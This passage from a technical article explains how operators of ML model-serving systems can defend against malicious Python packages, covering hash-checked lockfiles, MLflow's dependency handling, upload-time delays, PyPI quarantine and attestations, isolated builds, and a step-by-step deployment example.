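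Since version 23.1, pip reuses cached wheels it built earlier on the same machine, even in hash-checking mode. It compares the listed hash with that of the original source archive rather than the wheel, so if a malicious build tool had altered the wheel, later installations on that machine could reuse it and still pass the check.

Some operators use a constraints file to limit the versions of their build tools. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 says that ordinary constraints files no longer affect build environments. Operators must now use `--build-constraint`, and anyone who upgraded pip without noticing the change has lost those limits.

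It is simpler to refuse source distributions altogether. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends this command:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

`--only-binary :all:` restricts pip to wheels, and `--no-deps` stops it from adding packages that aren't on the list. A publisher can get much the same result as `--only-binary` for one package by listing only its wheels' hashes, because pip will then reject the source archive. Requiring wheels rarely causes problems for popular libraries. Veracode cites a count in which only one of the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI had no wheel. However, a model that depends on an obscure research package may fail to install, and malicious wheels can still run code at startup or on import.

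### uv.lock, pylock.toml and conda-lock

A requirements file with a hash for every package is a kind of lockfile, but dedicated formats record more. For example, `uv.lock` records which index each package came from. uv can convert `uv.lock` to a requirements file, but Astral's *Exporting a lockfile* recommends against keeping both, because `uv.lock` has features that a requirements file can't express.

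Cannon (2024), in *PEP 751*, proposed a common format called `pylock.toml`, which the Python project accepted on 31 March 2025. A shortened entry for numpy might read:

```
[[packages]]
name = "numpy"
version = "1.24.3"

[[packages.wheels]]
url = "<address of the Linux wheel>"
hashes = {sha256 = "<hash of the Linux wheel>"}
```

The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for each wheel or source archive. The installer must choose the wheel from the lockfile alone, then check the download against the hash. This prevents dependency confusion because the installer never compares candidates from different indexes. The format has no field for build tools, so a source distribution in a `pylock.toml` has the gap that Veracode described.

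The specification also covers services that install dependencies automatically. Under its rules, a service called "spam" should look for a file named `pylock.spam.toml` first, and use `pylock.toml` only if that doesn't exist. This helps publishers whose model needs different packages on different platforms. But a malicious publisher could put a clean `pylock.toml` in a model package for reviewers to read, and a second lockfile that only the target service would use.

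Support for the format is still new. According to InfoQ (2026), only uv could install from a `pylock.toml` until pip 26.1 came out in April 2026. PyPA's *Announcement* of that release calls pip's support experimental and warns that a later version may change or remove it. Pipenv can also read the format, and uses it instead of its own lockfile if a project has both, according to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*.

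Pip checks the hashes in a `pylock.toml` by default. But the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* warns that without `--no-deps`, pip can install dependencies that are missing from the lockfile. Hash-checking mode for a requirements file is stricter, because a missing dependency causes an error.

Pip can also write lockfiles, using the experimental command `pip lock`. PyPA's *pip lock* guarantees the result only for the Python version and platform on which the developer ran the command, so a lockfile made on a Mac laptop may not work on a Linux server. Willison (2026) ran the command on two packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a 519-line file.

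A separate tool, conda-lock, turns a conda environment file into a list of exact packages for each platform, with hashes. MLflow does not use it. The `conda.yaml` that MLflow writes pins the version of Python but sets only an upper limit for pip, because new pip releases take a while to reach conda-forge. It does not pin the other packages that conda installs to support Python.

### What MLflow records

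MLflow's *Secure Installs* tells people who install MLflow to generate a requirements list with `pip-compile --generate-hashes` and install from it with `--require-hashes` and `--only-binary :all:`. But by default, the requirements files that MLflow saves with models contain direct pins and no hashes.

Since MLflow 2.16.0, developers have been able to lock all of a model's dependencies by setting `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES` to true. In MLflow's source code as of July 2026, this setting runs `uv pip compile` on the inferred dependency list without `--generate-hashes`, so the result has exact versions for every package but no hashes. If uv isn't installed, MLflow skips this step and records this only in its debugging log. If uv fails, MLflow prints a warning. In both cases it saves the unlocked list, so developers who rely on this setting should check the saved file to confirm that the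 dependencies were locked.

The setting also makes uv choose versions from scratch when the developer logs the model. MLflow warns that these may differ from the versions on the developer's machine, so uv could pick a hijacked release if one is available at that moment. Suppose a developer with the harmless LiteLLM 1.106.2 installed had logged a DSPy model at noon UTC on 21 October 2026, and MLflow's inferred list included DSPy but not LiteLLM. uv would have chosen the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, and MLflow would have saved that pin in the model, although the developer had never installed that version.

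Using an existing `uv.lock` avoids this, because it contains the versions the developer tested. Since version 3.11.1, MLflow has supported these files by exporting them with `uv export`. When Astral added that command, its *Projects* (2024) described the output as a flat list of requirements with their hashes. Users can turn the hashes off.

MLflow almost certainly leaves hashes out of the `requirements.txt` it saves with a model. Its code for merging duplicate entries has a special case for `torch==2.7.1+cu128`, which comes from `uv export` according to a comment, and a plain `torch==2.7.1` from elsewhere. MLflow must parse both lines to compare them, and according to another comment in the same file, its parser rejects lines with hashes. Developers can check their own release by searching a saved `requirements.txt` for `--hash`.

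The copy of `uv.lock` that MLflow puts in the model package keeps the hashes. By default, uv checks a hash if there is one and continues if there isn't, according to *hash.rs* in Astral's source code. Entries for PyPI packages normally have hashes, so uv checks them when an operator restores the environment with `uv sync`. Adding `--locked` is best because `uv sync` otherwise updates a lockfile that no longer matches the project's `pyproject.toml`.

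A model saved from a uv project therefore contains a `uv.lock` with hashes and a `requirements.txt` that probably has none. MLflow's default environment manager, `virtualenv`, installs from `requirements.txt` with pip. The two files can also list different packages, because any requirements that the developer adds while logging the model go only into `requirements.txt`. An operator should review the file that the serving tool will install from.

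Developers can also supply their own complete list with hashes through the `pip_requirements` parameter, and MLflow saves those lines unchanged. This takes some care:

- If the list doesn't include MLflow, MLflow adds a pin for itself without a hash, and pip then rejects the whole file. The same happens if the list has a hashed entry for `mlflow-skinny`, because MLflow doesn't recognise that name on a line with a hash.
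- Adding hashed packages through `extra_pip_requirements` fails too, since it mixes them with the unhashed packages that MLflow inferred.
- Turning on `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES` as well removes the hashes, because `uv pip compile` doesn't write them unless asked.

The last mistake is the most dangerous because the model still installs. Even a correct list doesn't cover pip, setuptools and wheel, which MLflow pins without hashes in `python_env.yaml` and installs first.

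### Which attacks each list stops

The table assumes that the operator uses pip and accepts only wheels.

| Attack | Names only | Direct pins | Full lock | Lock with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting, with the wrong name already in the list | Installs the fake | Installs the fake if it has that version | Installs the fake | Installs the fake |
| Dependency confusion with a higher version number | Installs the fake | Protects direct dependencies only | Stops it | Stops it |
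| Dependency confusion with the same version number | May install the fake | May install the fake | May install the fake | Stops it |
| Hijacked release published after the list | Installs it | Protects direct dependencies only | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hijacked release that the developer recorded in the list | Not applicable, as the list records no versions | Installs it | Installs it | Installs it |
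| Altered file on an index or mirror | Installs it | Installs it | Installs it | Stops it |
| Malicious publisher | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Moving from direct pins to a full lock adds the most protection against the attacks that have happened so far. A full lock made before each attack would have kept out the bad releases of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and agent-framework, because none of those attackers altered an existing version. Hashes would have added nothing in those cases. They would have helped more with `torchtriton`, because a hash of the genuine file would have excluded the fake package whatever its version number, which is unknown.

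A lock also reduces how often an operator is exposed to new releases. Suppose a hijacked release is available for three hours, and a developer updates the lockfile once a week at a random time. The chance of recording the bad release is:

```
1 - exp(-(1/7) × (3/24)) = 1.8%
```

With fifty unlocked builds a day, the chance of at least one bad installation was 99.8%. The drawback of a lockfile is that a bad release stays in it, whereas a list of package names produces clean environments again once PyPI removes the malware.

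### A hash doesn't show that a file is safe

In ordinary software development, the same team often writes a lockfile and installs from it. The team can use the hashes to check that nobody has changed the files since it wrote the lockfile. When an operator deploys a stranger's model, the publisher has chosen the files and written the hashes, so a successful check proves only that the operator received what the publisher chose.

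The following entry satisfies all of pip's rules for hash checking, for example:

```
numpy @ <address of a wheel on the publisher's server> \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of that wheel>
```

A malicious publisher's wheel can contain a working copy of numpy with a credential stealer added. `--only-binary :all:` doesn't block it, because the file is a wheel. Someone who takes over an honest publisher's account can install the same malware by replacing the wheel's address and hash in the requirements file in a single edit.

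An operator can catch this trick without reading any code by comparing every hash in the list with those PyPI publishes for the same package and version. The hash of a modified numpy would match none of them. The comparison wouldn't reveal a typosquat or a hijacked release, because those files come from PyPI itself.

A `pylock.toml` can also record which build workflow published each package, which would help a reviewer spot a package from an unexpected source. The October release of LiteLLM came from the project's own workflow, so its record would have looked normal.

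Hashes are still useful to operators who deploy other people's models, because they keep a review valid. If a model's list contains only names or direct pins, an operator who inspects the packages today knows little about what pip will install next month. With a complete set of hashes and only wheels, the operator can inspect the files once and know that every later build will use the same ones. Someone still has to inspect them, and Willison's 519-line lockfile for two packages suggests how much work that involves. Most of the effort would go into the packages rather than the list.

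### What locking costs

Hashes are awkward for models that use a GPU. PyTorch publishes several builds of each version for different GPU software, with labels such as `2.7.1+cu128`, and each build has its own hash. An operator with different hardware can't substitute another build without changing the list of hashes. Lockfiles can use markers to select packages by operating system or Python version, but these markers don't describe the GPU, so the publisher has to supply several lockfiles or define named options for the operator to choose from.

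Locking also keeps known vulnerabilities in place. An operator who changes `numpy==1.24.3` to a patched version must also replace the hashes, and may have to add new dependencies. If the flaw is in scikit-learn, upgrading may stop a pickled model from loading, and the operator must then keep the vulnerable version or ask the publisher to save the model again. But an exact list makes vulnerable packages much easier to find. Astral's *CLI Reference* lists a `uv audit` command that checks a project's dependencies, and uv can export a lockfile as an inventory in CycloneDX format, which many security scanners read. I expect most operators would find monthly updates with an audit in between more practical than constant updates.

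A locked build fails if someone deletes one of its files from the index. If a file's recorded URL stops working, a `pylock.toml` installer may look for the file elsewhere on the recorded index, and the hash ensures that any replacement is identical. The installer can't recover a deleted file, so a company that needs to rebuild a model years later should keep its own copies of the wheels.

PyPI also lets projects "yank" a faulty release instead of deleting it. Pip ignores a yanked release unless a requirement pins that exact version, in which case pip installs it with a warning. Anyone who locked the faulty version will keep getting it, and they won't see the warning if their serving tool hides pip's output.

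## How can an operator stop a model from choosing what gets installed?

A publisher's lockfile specifies exactly which files will be downloaded, but the publisher still chooses them. To change that, the operator has to limit what the model's dependency files can install. The strictest way is to ignore those files. The loosest is to accept almost anything they list, as long as it has been public for a few days.

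### Ignoring the model's list

TorchServe installs a model's packages only if the operator enables this, and Xinference lets the operator turn installation off. MLflow can load a model into the Python environment already running. On SageMaker or Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, the operator can deploy a private copy of the model with `requirements.txt` deleted. The serving process then uses libraries that the operator has chosen, tested and locked.

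The drawback is that a saved model may need particular library versions, which is why requirements files exist. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping several environments, such as one for each scikit-learn release they support, and matching each model to one. The publisher's file is still useful as documentation, because MLflow's `load_model` compares it with the installed packages and logs every mismatch. This approach works well for a team that serves a few kinds of model, but badly for a platform that accepts all kinds, because someone has to decide what to do about every unusual library.

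Ignoring the list doesn't make the rest of the model package safe, since its weights and code files can still run the publisher's code.

### A private index of approved packages

An operator can also let pip read the model's list but restrict it to a private index of approved packages. On Databricks, a workspace administrator can make such an index the default for every model build. If a model needs a package that the index doesn't have, the build fails, and Databricks tells users to add the package to the private repository. The operator can have the package reviewed before it is added, preferably by someone other than the person waiting for the deployment.

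The approval should cover exact versions. An index that accepts every new release of an approved package name would have accepted the hijacked LiteLLM releases.

Many private indexes are mirrors that pass through all of PyPI. When pip asks for a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror fetches it from PyPI and keeps a copy. By itself this blocks very little, because a typosquat or a hijacked release can be installed through the mirror as easily as from PyPI. The mirror does give the operator a record of what each machine installed and one place to block a bad release. But it can also keep supplying malware that PyPI has withdrawn. PyPI now includes a project's quarantine status in the data that mirrors read, so a mirror could automatically stop supplying a quarantined project, but operators would need to check whether theirs does.

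A mirror is more useful if it delays new releases. *gem.coop*, a community server for Ruby packages, offers addresses that delay every new release by 48 hours, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Everyone who installs from those addresses gets the delay without changing any settings.

These measures don't help if pip can download packages from anywhere other than the private index. A line in the model's requirements file can add another index or point to a file on the publisher's server. If a firewall lets the build machine reach only the private index, a build that uses such a line fails.

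### Resolving once and reviewing the files

Some operators can't approve packages in advance because they don't know which models they will serve. They can treat the publisher's requirements file as a proposal. One build works out the full set of packages and downloads them, somebody reviews the files, and a second build makes the container image from those files alone. The serving machine never contacts a package index.

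An operator only needs to review files that it hasn't already accepted for another model. Reviewing a hundred packages for every model would be impractical, but most will usually have been accepted before. For each new package, a reviewer can check the spelling of the name, the project's history and whether the hash matches the one on PyPI. Checking for startup hooks takes seconds and would have flagged four of the hijacked releases of 2026: LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, and both bad versions of agent-framework.

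MLflow's `add_libraries_to_model` function creates a new version of a registered model with all its dependencies packed inside as wheels. This locks the dependency files in place, but the function doesn't check whether they are safe, so the operator still has to review them before anyone deploys that version.

### Overriding single entries

Replacing individual entries leaves the publisher much more choice. This call adds a LiteLLM pin to a saved model whose publisher pinned only DSPy:

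```
import mlflow.models.model as mm

mm.update_model_requirements(
    "runs:/<run_id>/model", "add", ["litellm==1.106.2"]
)
```

If the list already has an entry for the package, the function replaces its version. It edits the stored model in place, so nobody has to log the model again. But the publisher's next version will have the old list again.

To test other versions without changing the model, the operator can pass a `pip_requirements_override` list to `mlflow.models.predict`. Databricks presents both methods as ways to fix dependency problems, and they are weak security controls. Any entry the operator doesn't override still applies, as do the build tools in `python_env.yaml`. MLflow also appears to install the model's own list first and the overrides in a second pip command, so a malicious source distribution in the model's list would already have run before the overrides were installed.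 Overrides are best for removing a known bad version from a list the operator otherwise trusts.

### Delaying new releases

With an upload-time filter, the publisher can still name any package, but the installer ignores files that reached the index too recently. uv's setting is `exclude-newer`, and pip's is `--uploaded-prior-to`. According to *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026), pip's option first appeared in that version on 30 January 2026. It accepted only fixed dates until pip 26.1 added relative delays such as `P7D`, which means seven days. Operators can set the delay for a whole machine:

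```
# in pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D

# in uv.toml
exclude-newer = "P7D"
```

MLflow recommends a fixed date, set to when the user last checked the dependencies, because the same command then gives the same result months later. With a relative delay, the cutoff date moves forward each day, so it is better for unattended builds.

A configuration file is the practical place for the setting because serving tools start pip themselves, so operators can't easily add options to the command. But the `python_env.yaml` in MLflow's example model pins pip 23.3.2, which is older than the filter, and old versions of pip ignore `pip.conf` settings they don't recognise. The build would succeed with no filter and no warning. MLflow's `uv` environment manager should avoid this because it installs packages with the operator's own copy of uv.

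Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured how many malicious releases in past attacks would have been avoided by delaying the installation of new releases. The study reconstructed 12 hijackings carried out with stolen credentials, 10 on npm and 2 on PyPI, which produced 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, and the longest known exposure was 2.5 days.

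PyPI's own timings fit this pattern. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine for LiteLLM in March 2026, somewhat less than the three hours implied by Snyk's times, and 3 hours 42 minutes for `telnyx`, a communications library that attackers hijacked in the same campaign. None of these figures include hijacked releases that nobody has found yet, so the true success rate of a seven-day delay must be somewhat lower.

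The filter also has gaps that matter for models:

- It ignores Git addresses and local files, as MLflow points out, so it would not have stopped the malicious line in Deep-Live-Cam's requirements file.
- The index supplies the upload times. If the publisher's list adds the publisher's own index, those times can be false.
- A typosquat that has been on PyPI for a month passes.
- Conda has no such filter yet, although Mamba, a compatible replacement, gained one in August 2026.

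Some private indexes also cause problems because they don't report upload times. Pip's developers chose to make it stop with an error in that case, according to *Implement --uploaded-prior-to*. uv's filter has no effect on packages from such an index, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Protect Against Python Supply Chain Attacks with uv*. Choy (2026), in *ARTIFACTORY*, describes both installers having trouble behind JFrog's widely used mirror software. An operator can test a setup by requesting a version released that day and checking whether the installer refuses it.

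### Urgent fixes and the free-rider objection

A filter can't distinguish a security fix from any other new release. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues that this makes delays a bad trade-off, because users are certain to get every fix late in return for speculative protection against malware. Waiting for fixes is also becoming riskier. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attacks now arrive within hours of a fix and sometimes before it. LiteLLM had a vulnerability disclosure planned for 27 October 2026, six days after the hijack. If the fix came out with the disclosure, a seven-day filter would have blocked it until 3 November.

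Exceptions to the delay solve most of this problem. Setting pip's delay to `P0D` lifts it for one command, and PyPI suggests also pinning an exact version when doing so. The exception covers everything pip installs in that run, including brand-new transitive dependencies, so adding `--no-deps` is safer if the other packages are already installed. uv's `exclude-newer-package` setting changes the delay for a single package. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, waits three days by default and exempts security updates, according to SecurityWeek.

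An operator who delays new releases still needs to know when a security fix is available, so they should also run regular vulnerability audits. Before making an exception to the delay, they should look for a published advisory, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that a delay works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) makes the related point that past exposure times are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone waited.

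Both are partly right. In March, PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom had presumably installed it. But security companies also scan new uploads without waiting for someone to be infected. Positive Technologies found the fake DeepSeek clients that way, and three security companies caught the malicious agent-framework releases (Markovic, 2026, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*). Those scans would continue if everybody delayed installing new releases. The malware that would benefit from the delay is the kind that scanners miss, especially if it stays inactive for its first week or two.

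Universal adoption is a long way off. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the March attack took the newest version. The estimate is rough because it compares downloads during the attack with those in an average week.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue instead. The package index would hold every release for a few days while scanners examined it, and would notify the project's maintainers, so a maintainer whose token had been stolen would learn of the release before anyone could install it. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue on PyPI would also protect people who have never heard of upload-time filters. The queue is the better design, but PyPI would have to build and staff it, whereas an operator can set a delay today.

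### What PyPI's quarantine can do

PyPI's administrators used to respond to malware mainly by deleting the whole project. Deletion is hard to undo, so they first had to be sure the project was malicious. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a faster option. An administrator can hide a project from installers and stop its owner from changing it, then restore or delete it after an investigation. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one.

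PyPI has since automated part of this. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine without an administrator, as happened with `telnyx`. `telnyx` still stayed available for nearly two hours after the first report.

Quarantining a whole project also hides its good releases, so a build that pins an old, harmless version will fail unless the operator kept a copy. By November 2026 PyPI could quarantine single releases instead. This keeps the good releases available but leaves the project open to new uploads, such as the second malicious agent-framework release.

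Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add a malicious wheel to a version that operators pinned long ago. The rule inconveniences few projects. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the top 15,000 had added a Python 3.14 wheel to a release that old.

### What an attestation establishes

PyPI (2024) added signed attestations, which follow the PEP 740 standard, to Trusted Publishing, its system for uploads from registered build workflows. A Publish attestation identifies the workflow that uploaded a file, and a SLSA Build Provenance attestation also links the file to a source commit and a build platform. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* that PyPI began to show both on a Security tab in November 2026. The site also warns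 visitors when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous release, or when a project stops providing attestations.

Checking whether a new release lacks the attestations that earlier releases had would have caught only some of the malicious versions in the Ultralytics attack. The check would have flagged versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestations because the attacker uploaded them with a stolen token. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's own workflow, so they would have passed.

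LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have passed too, because the project's real workflow built it. This isn't rare. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. In *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing*, Woodruff calls the system "just a form of authentication" that can't show whether a package is safe. PyPI's *Security model* likewise leaves users to decide whether to trust the identity that signed a file.

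A missing attestation isn't good evidence of malware either. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four large indexes, including PyPI. The share is higher among active projects. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly released packages, 40% of those on PyPI had at least one attestation. An operator who required attestations for every dependency would still reject a lot of legitimate software.

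It makes more sense to stop a build when a package that used to have attestations no longer has them, or has a new signer. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives such checks as a reason for recording the signer in a `pylock.toml`. PyPI shows its warnings on a web page, which a serving tool never opens, so operators have to make the comparison in their own review.

### Keeping secrets out of the build

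Some malware will get past all of these checks. *On dependency cooldowns* advises operators of production services to assume that an attacker will run code there, and to separate network access from access to secrets. For a model server, that means splitting the image build into two jobs. The first job has no passwords. It downloads and installs the packages, then saves the finished image as a file. The second job has the password for the image store and uploads the file without running anything in it.

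The first job should have no cloud role as well as no stored passwords, because code running in it could use that role to request new tokens. The malicious agent-framework releases requested tokens from Azure and GitHub, although nobody has confirmed that they received any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Markovic that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". Paulsen also advises deleting the build environment after each job, which removes any startup hook or altered wheel left in it.

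Operators need to limit outbound traffic to a list of permitted addresses. Blocking suspicious addresses is much less effective because attackers use ordinary services, including webhook.site, GitHub and DNS in the hijackings and the torchtriton attack. A build machine that installs from one private index needs to look up only that index's name, so the operator can store its address on the machine and block DNS altogether.

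### From a downloaded model to a running service

Suppose an operator downloads a stranger's DSPy model at noon UTC on 21 October 2026, about 20 minutes after the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 reached PyPI. The model's requirements file reads:

```
--extra-index-url <the publisher's server>
mlflow==3.11.1
dspy==3.0.4
```

1. The operator downloads the model package without running any MLflow command that builds an environment, and reads all three dependency files. The check is for index options, web addresses, local paths and unfamiliar names. It finds the publisher's index, which neither package needs.

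2. The operator writes a new list, `model.in`, with only the two package lines. From here on, no installer reads the publisher's files.

3. A disposable machine, which has no credentials and can reach only PyPI, works out the full list:

   ```
   uv pip compile model.in --exclude-newer "7 days" \
       --only-binary :all: --generate-hashes -o model.lock
   ```

   The check is the age of each file. uv skips LiteLLM 1.107.0 and takes the newest suitable version from before 14 October.

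4. The same machine downloads the wheels and lists any startup hooks in them:

   ```
   pip download -r model.lock -d wheels \
       --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all:

   for w in wheels/*.whl; do
       unzip -l "$w" | grep -E '^Archive|\.pth$|\.start$|customize'
   done
   ```

A few legitimate packages, including setuptools, install hooks too, so the operator has to check each result. The operator also compares `model.lock` with the lists for earlier models, reviews anything new, and runs a vulnerability audit.

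5. A build job with no network access makes the image, using the operator's own Python and pip:

   ```
   pip install --no-index --find-links wheels \
       --require-hashes --no-deps -r model.lock
   ```

   The hashes confirm that these are the files from the review. If one is missing or different, the build stops.

6. The operator loads the model in a test container and sends it sample inputs. DSPy programs call a language model, so the container gets a local stand-in for that service and a fake key. The check is the firewall's log. Some libraries send harmless usage statistics, but an unexplained attempt to reach an outside address is a reason to stop.

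7. A separate job, which never runs the image, uploads it to the company's store and records its hash together with `model.lock`.

8. The service starts from that exact image, with MLflow's environment manager set to `local`. It gets one real key, with a spending limit, and can connect only to the language-model provider. If anything in the container tries to install a package, pip can't reach an index and the attempt fails.

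LiteLLM's staff learned of the hijack about an hour after this deployment began. An operator who had kept `model.lock` could search it for version 1.107.0 and know within seconds that the service wasn't affected.
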